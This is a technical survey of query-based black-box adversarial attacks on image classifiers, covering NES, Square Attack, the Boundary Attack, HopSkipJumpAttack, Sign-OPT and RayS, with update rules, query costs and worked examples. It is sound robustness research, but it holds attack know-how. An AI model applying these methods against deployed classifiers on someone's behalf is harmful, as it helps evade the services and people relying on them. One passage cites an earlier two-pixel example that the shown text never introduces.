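Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that NES is nearly equivalent to a least-squares estimate, which is the best available to an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. *Prior Convictions* uses two things attackers do know about the gradient beforehand, called priors.

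An attacker can use two regularities in the gradient to estimate it. First, the gradient changes little from one step to the next. The cosine similarity of successive gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically about 0.9, yet NES discards its estimate after each step. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate one value for a whole square tile. Tiles of $k$ by $k$ pixels reduce the number of variables by a factor of $k^2$, much like ZOO's coarse noise pattern.

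The resulting method borrows from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated choices in which one learns only the outcome of the choice one made. The attack keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient. In each round it draws a random direction $u$ and compares two variants of the guess, one leaning towards $u$ and one leaning away. In the L2 version the update is

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\, \frac{L\left(x + \gamma(v + \rho u)\right) - L\left(x + \gamma(v - \rho u)\right)}{\gamma\rho}\, u,$$

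where $L$ is the loss the attacker wants to raise, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\gamma$ and $\rho$ are small constants. If leaning towards $u$ raises the loss more, the guess turns towards $u$. The picture then moves a step along $v$. A round costs only two queries, because the guess already contains what earlier rounds learned.

For untargeted L∞ attacks on Inception-v3 with at most 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of pictures. Reusing earlier gradient estimates reduced the failure rate to 11.6%, and adding tiles reduced it to 4.6%. Successful attacks took an average of 1,735 queries with NES and 1,117 with the bandit attack that uses both of these priors. These averages understate the improvement because the bandit attack also succeeded on harder pictures. On the pictures where NES succeeded, the bandit attack needed an average of only 703 queries.

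### Search without a gradient

The next attacks did not estimate the gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) proposed SimBA, which fits into fewer than 20 lines of code. It picks a random direction from a fixed set, adds a small step along it, and keeps the change if the true class's score falls. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the step, and if that also fails, it discards the direction. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

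All directions in the set are at right angles to each other and have length 1, so steps never cancel or reinforce one another. After $T$ updates with step size $\epsilon$, the L2 distance from the original picture is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$. With the paper's step of 0.2, 100 updates move the picture by at most 2.

Each direction can be a single colour value of one pixel or a smooth wave pattern across the whole picture. In tests on a ResNet-50 network, adding or subtracting the step lowered the true class's score for 73% of pixel directions and 98% of wave directions. The median untargeted attack on ImageNet needed 944 queries with pixels and 582 with waves. Waves were less dependable on difficult pictures, and in targeted attacks they still failed on about 2.5% of pictures after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version always succeeded.

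SimBA can't correct its mistakes, because it uses each direction only once. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) found that SimBA stops making progress once it has used up a fixed L2 budget. Under a budget of 5, the wave version failed on 12.7% of pictures for ResNet-50 and 35.5% for Inception-v3. Guo and colleagues had reported a 2.2% failure rate on ResNet-50 without such a limit.

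The Square Attack avoids this by allowing later changes to overwrite earlier ones. In its L∞ version, it works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position and, for each of the three colours, set the shift in the whole square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
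3. Query the classifier, and keep the new square only if the true class's lead over the strongest other class has shrunk.
4. Repeat with smaller squares as the search goes on, until the label changes or the queries run out.

The first squares cover 5% of the picture, or 67 by 67 pixels for Inception-v3. With a budget of 10,000 queries, their area halves eight times, to about 4 by 4 pixels. The attack keeps nearly every colour value at one end of its permitted range, because successful L∞ attacks usually end up there.

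Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer processes the image in small square windows. A window responds most strongly when the change covers it completely, and for a given number of pixels, a square covers the most windows. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 windows of 3 by 3 pixels, while a 4 by 9 rectangle of the same area contains 14 and a 3 by 12 one contains 10. On ResNet-50, attacks needed an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles, and 401 with the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign. On VGG-16, the stripes alone changed the label in at least half of the successful attacks.

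In the results for Inception-v3 at an L∞ budget of 0.05, the number of queries needed fell between 2018 and 2019. The Parsimonious and SignHunter attacks also switch perturbation values between the two ends of their allowed range, but on a fixed grid.

| Attack | Failures, untargeted | Average queries, untargeted | Failures, targeted | Median queries, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 0.8% | 11,550 |
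| Bandits, both priors | 3.4% | 957 | 7.5% | 18,053 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 | 0.0% | 5,116 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 1.1% | 5,481 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 0.0% | 2,859 |

The NES figures come from the two papers by Ilyas and co-authors, and the others from Andriushchenko and colleagues. The Andriushchenko group's bandit figures for untargeted attacks are better than the originally published ones because the group fixed an error in the published code. The limit was 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, it was a million queries for NES and 100,000 for the other methods, so the targeted failure rates are not fully comparable.

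Small differences between such figures mean little, because results for the same attack can vary widely between papers. For the bandit attack on ResNet-50 at an L2 distance of about 5, Guo and colleagues reported an average of 5,251 queries, while Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 939. The figures also depend on the perturbation budget. Reducing it to 4/255, the usual value for ImageNet, raises the untargeted Square Attack's median on Inception-v3 from 24 queries to 391 and its failure rate from 0.3% to 5.4%. The L2 version of the Square Attack is weaker than the L∞ version. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, it failed on 33.5% of pictures, more than the bandit attack or SimBA.

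Random search can also get past gradient masking. Finite differences compare scores at nearly identical inputs, which gives no useful signal where the loss is locally flat, but the Square Attack makes large jumps. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried it on a robustly trained MNIST network whose gradients were known to be misleading under L2 budgets. At a budget of 2.5, white-box PGD with 100 random starts left 36.0% robust accuracy, and a single run of the Square Attack left 2.4%. This is one reason the Square Attack became part of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences.

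### The position in 2026

The Square Attack is still a standard choice. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) uses it for score-based attacks on election classifiers, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) describe the same shift from gradient estimation to random search, but design their defence against both.

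Newer methods have improved on it in some respects. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces the squares with regions that follow the contents of the picture. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks and ranked MCG first among those that use scores. MCG is one of a group of attacks that also use a substitute model, and this group needed the fewest queries and the smallest changes to the picture. An attacker who can train or download a suitable substitute therefore has reason to combine transfer with queries.

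How well a query-based attack works also depends on the classifier. Zheng and colleagues found the newer architectures ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 harder to attack with queries than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and *RobustBlack* (2024) warns that the Square Attack's performance varies with the architecture. Query counts measured on Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 may therefore be too low for newer models.

According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest score-based attacks need only dozens of queries, whereas label-only attacks need thousands. The Square Attack's median query count is in the dozens for untargeted attacks at the large perturbation budget of 0.05, but not for targeted attacks or at a budget of 4/255.

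## How can an attack work when only the predicted label is visible?

The Square Attack and similar searches work by comparing scores, so they have nothing to compare when the classifier returns only a label. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) replaced the logits in Carlini and Wagner's loss with the label. The loss is then 1 where the classifier is right and −1 where it is wrong, so a finite difference is zero unless its two inputs lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary.

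A label carries useful information near the boundary where it changes, as a small example shows. Suppose a picture has only two values, both measured as changes from the original, which is at (0, 0). The label becomes wrong where the first coordinate exceeds 1, whatever the second is. At the original, changing either coordinate by 0.01 leaves the label as it was. At the boundary point (1, 1.333), raising the first coordinate by 0.01 makes the label wrong and lowering it makes the label right, while changing the second has no effect. A few queries there reveal which way the boundary faces. The true class loses its lead fastest at right angles to the boundary, so this is the direction of the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute. The attacker does not learn how steep the gradient is, but does not need to.

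Label-only attacks therefore mostly start from an input that the classifier already gets wrong, however different it is from the original, and move it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. This is the opposite order to attacks that follow a gradient or a score. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that this approach confines the search to a narrow region around the decision boundary.

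An attacker who sees only labels can also use bends in the decision boundary to work out a ReLU network's internal structure. ReLU networks are a common type whose units output zero for any negative input, and their boundaries consist of flat pieces. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) builds on a 2025 observation by Carlini and co-authors that these pieces meet at a bend exactly where a single unit switches on or off.

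### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues introduced the first label-only attack that worked on large image networks, the Boundary Attack. For an untargeted attack, it starts from random pixel noise and draws again if the classifier happens to give the noise the original picture's label. For a targeted attack, it starts from any picture that the classifier assigns to the target class. Each round then goes as follows:

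1. Draw random noise and scale its length to a fraction $\delta$ of the current distance from the original.
2. Add the noise, then pull the result back to the same distance from the original as before. This is the sideways step. Query the classifier, and give up on this step if the label is no longer the wrong one.
3. Otherwise, move towards the original by a fraction $\epsilon$ of the distance, query again, and keep the new picture if the label is still wrong.

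In the two-value example, suppose the attack has reached (1, 1.333), at a distance of 1.667 from the original, and $\delta$ is 0.1. In two dimensions, a sideways step can go only two ways around the circle. One leads to (0.862, 1.426), where the label is right again, so the attack rejects it. The other leads to (1.128, 1.227), where the label is still wrong. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the inward step then reaches (1.071, 1.166), which reduces the distance to 1.583.

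The attack adjusts the size of each kind of step according to how often it succeeds. If the sideways steps are short enough that the boundary is nearly flat across them, about half should land on the wrong-label side, as in the example. If far fewer than half do, the steps are too long for the shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. If about half or more do, it lengthens them. It adjusts $\epsilon$ in the same way, based on how often the inward steps succeed. At the boundary point nearest to the original, (1, 0) in the example, both sideways steps and any inward step restore the right label, so $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero and the attack stops.

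The software library Foolbox contains the reference version of the attack. It starts both fractions at 0.01, multiplies or divides them by 1.5 at each adjustment, and stops once $\epsilon$ is below 0.0000001 or after 25,000 steps. Since the attack needs only a yes-or-no answer to each query, an attacker can also use it for other goals, such as removing the true class from the top five or making a speech recogniser get a certain share of words wrong.

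### Results on public models

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three that use exact gradients: the fast gradient sign method, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. For each picture, they divided the squared L2 distance by the number of colour values. They reported the median over 1,000 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and over 250 from ImageNet. The last three columns show results for ImageNet networks.

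| Untargeted attack | MNIST (× 10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (× 10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (× 10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (× 10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The table gives squared distances, so the distances themselves differ by less than it suggests. On the three ImageNet networks, the Boundary Attack's changes were 12% to 24% larger than DeepFool's and 7% to 33% smaller than the Carlini-Wagner attack's. The Boundary Attack uses less information than the Carlini-Wagner attack, so its smaller changes mainly show that the Carlini-Wagner attack, at its default settings, had not found the smallest changes possible. In targeted attacks, the Boundary Attack was compared only with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which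 found smaller changes on every dataset. On VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's changes were about 32% larger.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the ResNet-50 figure corresponds to a typical change of about 0.0003 per colour value. That is less than a tenth of one step in an ordinary image file, so an attacker who must upload such a file would have to round the picture's colour values.

Attacking without gradients took many more queries. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed an average of about 1.2 million forward passes over 20 pictures, and each forward pass is one query. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward passes and 16,000 backward passes (the computation that yields a gradient), and DeepFool needed 7 and 37. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 1.2 million queries would cost about $2,900. That count is for a run that continues until it can no longer improve, but it takes far fewer queries to make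 a picture that looks unaltered to a person. In one targeted example, the attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries the picture looked like a cat, with no visible trace of the dog, and the network still labelled it a Dalmatian. Foolbox's default limit of 25,000 steps, at one or two queries each, also ends a run long before 1.2 million queries.

The attack is slow because random directions are rarely useful in a space with so many dimensions. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and a random step typically moves only about 1/388 of its length in any given direction. The end point of the walk also depends partly on chance. Ten runs on the same picture arrived at two different adversarial examples, both about equally far from the original.

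### HopSkipJumpAttack

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) attributes the Boundary Attack's low efficiency to its blind search. Chen and colleagues had already pointed out that the attack wastes information by discarding every step that restores the right label. Such a step is as informative as a successful one because it shows which direction to avoid. Their HopSkipJumpAttack uses both outcomes to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, then takes one large step in that direction.

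Let $\phi(x')$ be 1 if the classifier gives $x'$ a label the attacker wants and −1 if it does not. At a boundary point $x_t$, the attack draws $B$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$ of length 1, tries a short step of length $\delta$ along each, and averages the directions, with the answers as signs:

$$\widetilde{\nabla S}(x_t, \delta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b.$$

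$S$ is the wrong label's lead over the right one, which the attacker cannot see. The attacker adds the directions that reach the wrong label and subtracts those that return to the right one. In the sum, the components along the boundary tend to cancel, while those across it add up.

Ilyas and colleagues' label-only method uses 50 queries at each point to build a substitute for the classifier's score. HopSkipJumpAttack uses one query per point, because at the decision boundary a single label gives the sign of the slope in the direction tested. It then averages over many directions to estimate the direction of the gradient.

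One iteration has three stages:

1. **Search for the boundary.** The attack tests the midpoint of the line between the current misclassified picture and the original, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. It stops on the wrong-label side, a tiny distance from the boundary.
2. **Estimate the direction.** It uses 100 random directions in the first iteration and $100\sqrt{t}$ in iteration $t$, so the estimate becomes less noisy as the attack goes on.
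3. **Choose the step.** It tries a step whose length is the current distance from the original divided by $\sqrt{t}$. If that restores the right label, it halves the step until the label is wrong again.

In the L2 version, the binary search narrows the line to a fraction $d^{-3/2}$ of its length, where $d$ is the number of colour values. This takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 26 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so the second stage uses most of the queries.

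The step length $\delta$ used in the second stage depends on the same precision. If $\delta$ is too short, no test point crosses the small gap that the binary search left, so all the answers are the same. Chen and colleagues set $\delta$ to the current point's distance from the original input, divided by $d$. A random direction has about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length at right angles to the boundary, so a test point typically moves towards or away from the boundary by $d^{-3/2}$ of that distance, which is about the largest gap the binary search can leave.

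Since the gap puts the starting point slightly inside the wrong-label region, more than half of the answers tend to be 1. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the average answer $\bar\phi$, called the baseline:

$$\widehat{\nabla S}(x_t, \delta) = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \left(\phi(x_t + \delta u_b) - \bar\phi\right) u_b.$$

The attack also has an L∞ version, which the Boundary Attack lacks. This version uses only the signs of the estimate, so it moves every colour value by the same amount. It approaches the original image by clipping the changes to an ever smaller limit.

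### Two iterations in the plane

The two-value example shows how the stages fit together. The attack starts at (3, 4), a distance of 5 from the original, and the smallest possible distance is 1, at the point (1, 0). We can suppose for now that the attacker knows the exact direction across the boundary, which is (1, 0) everywhere.

The line from (3, 4) to the original crosses the boundary at (1, 1.333), so the binary search alone reduces the distance to 1.667. In the first iteration, a step of length 1.667 leads to (2.667, 1.333). This point is further from the original, but the line from it to the original crosses the boundary lower down, at (1, 0.5). In the second iteration, the step length is $1.118/\sqrt{2} = 0.791$, and the next crossing is at (1, 0.279).

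| Stage | Boundary point | Distance from the original | Next step ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first binary search | (1, 1.333) | 1.67 | (2.667, 1.333) |
| After iteration 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | (1.791, 0.5) |
| After iteration 2 | (1, 0.279) | 1.04 | – |

No step had to be halved, because moving straight across a flat boundary never restores the correct label. A step can fail when the boundary curves or the direction is wrong.

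A real attacker has to estimate the direction. Suppose the attack at (1, 1.333) draws the directions (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.6). The first and third lead to the wrong label and the second to the right one, so the signed sum is

$$(0.6, 0.8) - (-0.8, 0.6) + (0.8, 0.6) = (2.2, 0.8),$$

which is 20 degrees off the true direction. All three directions happened to point upwards, and this biased the sum. The average answer is 1/3, and subtracting it changes the estimate to (1, 0.067), which is off by only 4 degrees. With the first estimate, the distance after one iteration would be 1.24, and with the second 1.14, compared with 1.12 for the exact direction.

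Estimates are much rougher for real pictures. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, give an approximate formula for the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction. At the boundary of a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, it becomes

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi(d-1)}{2B}}}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 picture and 100 directions, this cosine is 0.14, which corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees. A single random direction would typically give 0.014. For a 224 by 224 pixel picture, 100 directions give about 0.02.

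### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove three theorems about parts of their method. The first is about where the boundary points end up if the attack has exact gradients. It assumes that the lead $S$ is smooth and has a gradient that stays clear of zero along the boundary. Let $r_t$ be the cosine of the angle between the gradient at $x_t$ and the line from the original to $x_t$. If the step length is the distance times $t^{-q}$, with $q$ strictly between 1/2 and 1, then for some constant $c$

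$$0 \le 1 - r_t \le c\, t^{q-1}.$$

So $r_t$ approaches 1, which means the line from the original gets closer to meeting the boundary at a right angle. In the example, the cosine rises from 0.60 to 0.89 to 0.96.

A point where the line meets the boundary at a right angle is a stationary point, but it may not be the nearest boundary point. Suppose the label in the example also became wrong when the second coordinate fell below −0.5. The nearest adversarial example would then lie just beyond (0, −0.5), at half the distance, but the attack from (3, 4) would still go to (1, 0). The algorithm also sets $q$ to exactly 1/2, just outside the range that the theorem covers. Chen and colleagues defend that choice with an experiment on a CIFAR-10 network, where it did best among the rules they tried, including constant steps and steps that shrink in proportion to $1/t$.

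The second theorem shows that the estimate, averaged over all possible random directions, points the right way in the limit as $\delta$ goes to zero. It assumes a point exactly on the boundary, and it does not bound the error of one estimate from 100 directions. The third shows that the baseline reduces the random error when the answers are sufficiently lopsided. None of the three theorems covers the attack as it runs in practice, with noisy estimates at points slightly off the boundary.

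### Minimising the distance along a direction

Cheng, Le and colleagues had found another way to get a smooth quantity from labels. For any direction $\theta$ from the original $x$, they define $g(\theta)$ as the distance at which the label first becomes wrong, and search for the direction that makes it smallest. In the example, $g$ is 1.667 in the direction (3, 4) and 1.640 in the slightly different direction (3, 3.9). A small change in direction changes the distance only a little, even though the label changes abruptly, so finite differences work again. However, each value of $g$ requires its own binary search.

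Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, avoid most of these searches by asking only whether a turn makes the distance shorter or longer. For a small turn $u$ of size $\epsilon$, one query at the old distance along the new direction is enough:

$$x + g(\theta)\,\frac{\theta + \epsilon u}{\|\theta + \epsilon u\|}.$$

If the label at the test point is already wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction. Turning from (3, 4) to (3, 3.9) gives a test point whose first coordinate is 1.016, so the label is wrong and the turn is an improvement. The Boundary Attack's sideways step makes the same query, at a point whose distance from the original is unchanged. The Boundary Attack uses the label to accept or reject one step, whereas Sign-OPT combines the labels from many turns to estimate the slope, as HopSkipJumpAttack does.

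Sign-OPT has a convergence theorem for the whole procedure, but this too only concerns reaching a point where the slope is small. After $T$ iterations with $Q$ queries per slope estimate, the bound on the expected slope is proportional to $\sqrt{d/T} + d/\sqrt{Q}$. More iterations don't reduce the second term, which is small only when $Q$ is large compared with $d^2$, or about 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 picture. No attacker would use that many queries on one estimate, so the evidence that the attack works at ordinary settings comes from experiments. Xu and colleagues kept the same objective and added momentum, estimating the slope at a direction slightly ahead of the current one.

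### Why masked gradients do not help

Hiding gradients does not stop these attacks, because they use only the predicted label. If defensive distillation only rescaled the logits, the predicted labels would stay the same. Given the same random numbers, the Boundary Attack would then send the same queries to a network with and without distillation and end at the same picture. If the attack has to change the picture more to fool the distilled network, distillation must have moved the decision boundary.

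Brendel and colleagues ran this test on distilled networks, giving the attack only the labels. The fast gradient sign method failed on both networks. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack's median squared distance per value was 0.0036 without distillation and 0.0042 with it, an increase of about 8% in the distance itself. They concluded that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. Their CIFAR-10 result fits that conclusion less well. The squared figure more than doubled, from 5.6 to 13 millionths, so the distance grew by about half. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack had also needed larger changes on a distilled CIFAR-10 network. Distillation seems to have moved the boundary somewhat on CIFAR-10, but not far enough to stop either attack.

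HopSkipJumpAttack gave similar results on MNIST. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, it succeeded against 86% of pictures on a distilled network after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000. Chen and colleagues also attacked a classifier with no gradient, which turned every pixel black or white and passed the result to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. With a cut-off of 0.1 between black and white, the attack found an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 3 for about 96% of pictures after 1,000 queries. With a cut-off of 0.5, slight changes to nearly black or nearly white pixels no longer had an effect, and the median distance reached 3 only after 3,000 queries.

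HopSkipJumpAttack did much worse against a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. At the same L∞ budget of 0.3, it succeeded on only 11.0% of pictures after 50,000 queries. An attack that had full access to the gradients and repeatedly stepped along their sign succeeded on 7.4%. Hidden gradients cannot explain the label-only attack's low success rate, so the training had probably moved the decision boundary further from most of the pictures.

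### Where label-only attacks are fragile

Targeted attacks depend heavily on where they begin. Chen and colleagues start theirs from an arbitrary picture of the target class, and they warn that the attack may get stuck at a poor local minimum. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured a related difficulty for attacks that change every colour value by the same amount. They shifted the original picture's values by larger and larger amounts, raising each value that was higher in a target-class picture and lowering each that was lower. The label changed to the target class at some point for 38.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 10.1% of ImageNet pictures. When they used a picture of some other class instead, the rates were 21.5% and 0.5%. Their attack therefore generates many varied directions from target-class pictures and tries each with a single query before refining one that works.

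Wrong labels also weaken the attack, because its binary search relies on every label. One wrong label can send the search into the half of the line that contains no boundary, and the directions the attack then tests give it no information. On MNIST the search takes about 15 queries, so if each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, more than half of the searches contain at least one error. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that randomly changing 5% of the labels raised HopSkipJumpAttack's median perturbation on MNIST from 0.006 to 0.022, and changing 10% raised it to 0.036. They replaced the binary search with one that estimates the noise as it goes and takes more samples where the labels are less reliable. With that change, the median stayed at 0.006 at both noise levels.

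All these attacks also have to send queries close to the boundary. Chen and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a service could exploit it by restricting such queries, or by answering "unknown" when the classifier has little confidence in any label.

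## How many queries does a label-only attack need?

The best label-only attacks of 2026 need a few dozen queries for an untargeted attack with a large L∞ perturbation budget, and many thousands for a targeted attack on an ImageNet image. The Boundary Attack of 2017 needed about 1.2 million to finish. Attacks use most of their queries to estimate which way the decision boundary faces, which gets harder as the number of colour values in the image grows.

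### Why larger pictures cost more

Suppose the boundary is flat, and the attacker at a boundary point tries $B$ random directions of length 1 in a picture with $d$ colour values. As in HopSkipJumpAttack, the attacker adds the directions that give the wrong label and subtracts the others. Each direction then contributes about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ at right angles to the boundary, always towards the wrong label, so these parts add up to $B\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. The rest of each direction has a length of almost 1 and points somewhere along the boundary. These parts mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of only about $\sqrt{B}$. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is the useful part divided by the total length:

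$$\cos \approx \frac{B\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}}{\sqrt{B^2 \cdot 2/(\pi d) + B}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi d}{2B}}}.$$

For large $d$ this matches the formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

| Directions tested | CIFAR-10 picture ($d$ = 3,072) | ImageNet picture ($d$ = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so estimating the gradient direction to a cosine of 0.41 with the true one takes 49,000 queries instead of 1,000. The attacker also needs a new estimate at every new boundary point. HopSkipJumpAttack's schedule allows about five estimates on an ImageNet picture with 1,000 queries, and about 40 with 20,000.

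Choosing directions at right angles to one another helps a little. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* that the average cosine is then about $\sqrt{2B/(\pi d)}$, or 0.46 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 1,000 directions. An attacker who could measure the exact slope along each of those directions would get $\sqrt{B/d}$, or 0.57. A label at the boundary is therefore nearly as useful as a slope, and the attack needs many queries mainly because of the number of dimensions.

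### Three attacks at equal budgets

Chen and colleagues compared their HopSkipJumpAttack with the Boundary Attack and the Opt attack of Cheng and colleagues, using the same pictures and the same number of queries for each. The table shows the median L2 distance between the original and adversarial pictures, over 100 ImageNet pictures and for a ResNet-50 network.

| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 5,000 | Untargeted, 20,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 5,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
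|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| Opt | 33.6 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 84.4 | 71.8 | 53.8 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.84 | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

If the change is spread evenly over the picture, a distance of 36.9 means changing each colour value by about 24/255, 9.8 means about 6/255, and 0.84 means about half of 1/255. HopSkipJumpAttack got closer to the original picture with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Its targeted version was further away after 20,000 queries than the untargeted version was after 1,000.

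On CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJumpAttack needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to produce adversarial images about as close to the originals as those from the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. On ImageNet, its images were still farther from the originals than Carlini-Wagner's after 25,000 queries.

### Ray search

Opt and Sign-OPT search for the direction $\theta$ in which the label becomes wrong at the shortest distance from the original picture, $g(\theta)$. Sign-OPT replaces most of Opt's binary searches with single queries, and typically combines 200 answers into one estimate of the slope of $g$. That estimate has the same limit as HopSkipJumpAttack's.

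RayS, published by Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu in 2020, searches over directions instead of estimating slopes. It measures distance in L∞, where successful attacks usually move every value by the full amount allowed, so a direction can be written as a list of plus and minus signs. RayS starts with all signs positive, flips the signs in one block of the list, and keeps the flip if the label now changes at a smaller radius. After trying every block, it halves the block size and goes through the list again.

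In the earlier two-pixel picture, the cat's lead over the dog was $1 - 3a + 4b$. Raising both pixels by $r$ increases the lead. Flipping the first sign increases it further, but flipping only the second gives a lead of $1 - 7r$, which reaches zero at $r = 0.143$. No smaller L∞ change reaches the boundary. Real pictures have far too many sign patterns to try them all, and RayS relies on neighbouring pixels often needing the same sign.

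RayS still uses binary search to measure the radius, which takes about ten queries for an accuracy of 0.001. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *ADBA* that the attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better. Their approximate boundary comparison flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both resulting directions at the same radius. If only one changes the label, the attack keeps it. If both do, the attack tries a smaller radius, and if neither does, a larger one. If neither changes the label even at the best radius found so far, the attack drops both after two queries.

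Let $a$ be the chance that a direction changes the label at the test radius. If the two directions are independent, the test tells them apart with probability $2a(1-a)$, which reaches its maximum of one half when $a$ is one half. The attack therefore tests at the median of the radii it expects. It then needs an average of two tests, or four queries, to tell the directions apart. Across six ImageNet networks, the measured figure was 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round. On ResNet-50, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, ADBA's median version succeeded on 99.3% of pictures with a median of 273 queries, compared with 98.8% and 721 queries for RayS.

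RayS works only for untargeted L∞ attacks, as Ma and colleagues note, but it is still widely used. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* calls it a standard benchmark and tests it alongside ADBA and SurFree, an L2 attack that treats the boundary as flat.

### Searching fewer dimensions

An attacker who can't raise $B$ can search a smaller space instead. Xu and colleagues tested a version of their momentum attack, ARS-OPT, that draws its random directions from a space of 9,408 dimensions instead of the 268,203 of an Inception-v4 image. By the formula above, 100 directions then give a cosine of 0.08 instead of 0.015, but the 0.08 is the cosine with only the part of the gradient that lies inside the smaller space. The smaller space helps if that part holds more than 3.5% of the gradient's squared length, which is the ratio of the two dimensions. A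 space of the same size chosen at random would hold 3.5% on average and so give no advantage.

Spaces of smooth, low-frequency patterns do better because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. In *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that in 50 ImageNet pictures, the gradients of adjacent pixels often had the same sign if the pixels had similar values, and less often the more the values differed. Smoothing therefore hinders the attack at the edges of objects, so their method smooths its random noise everywhere except at those edges.

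QEBA is HopSkipJumpAttack with directions drawn from smaller spaces. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this change reduced the mean distance after 2,000 queries from 44.5 to 16.5 on Inception-v4, but only from 45.9 to 31.1 on a Swin Transformer, a newer type of network.

### Borrowing gradients from a substitute

An attacker can use a substitute model to get a candidate direction without querying the target. The attacker finds where the current ray crosses the substitute's boundary and computes the gradient of the substitute's logit difference there. Ma and colleagues prove that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the substitute's own $g$, a gradient that binary search alone can't provide.

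The attacker must decide how far to trust the substitute's direction. Suppose it has a cosine of 0.2 with the true direction in an image of 150,528 values. Sign-OPT's estimate from 200 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.03. If the attacker adds the substitute's direction to 199 random ones with equal weight, Ma and colleagues' formula gives about 0.04, much worse than the substitute alone. Their Prior-OPT attack instead uses a few extra queries to measure the slope of $g$ along the substitute's direction and along the sum of the random ones, then weights each by its slope.

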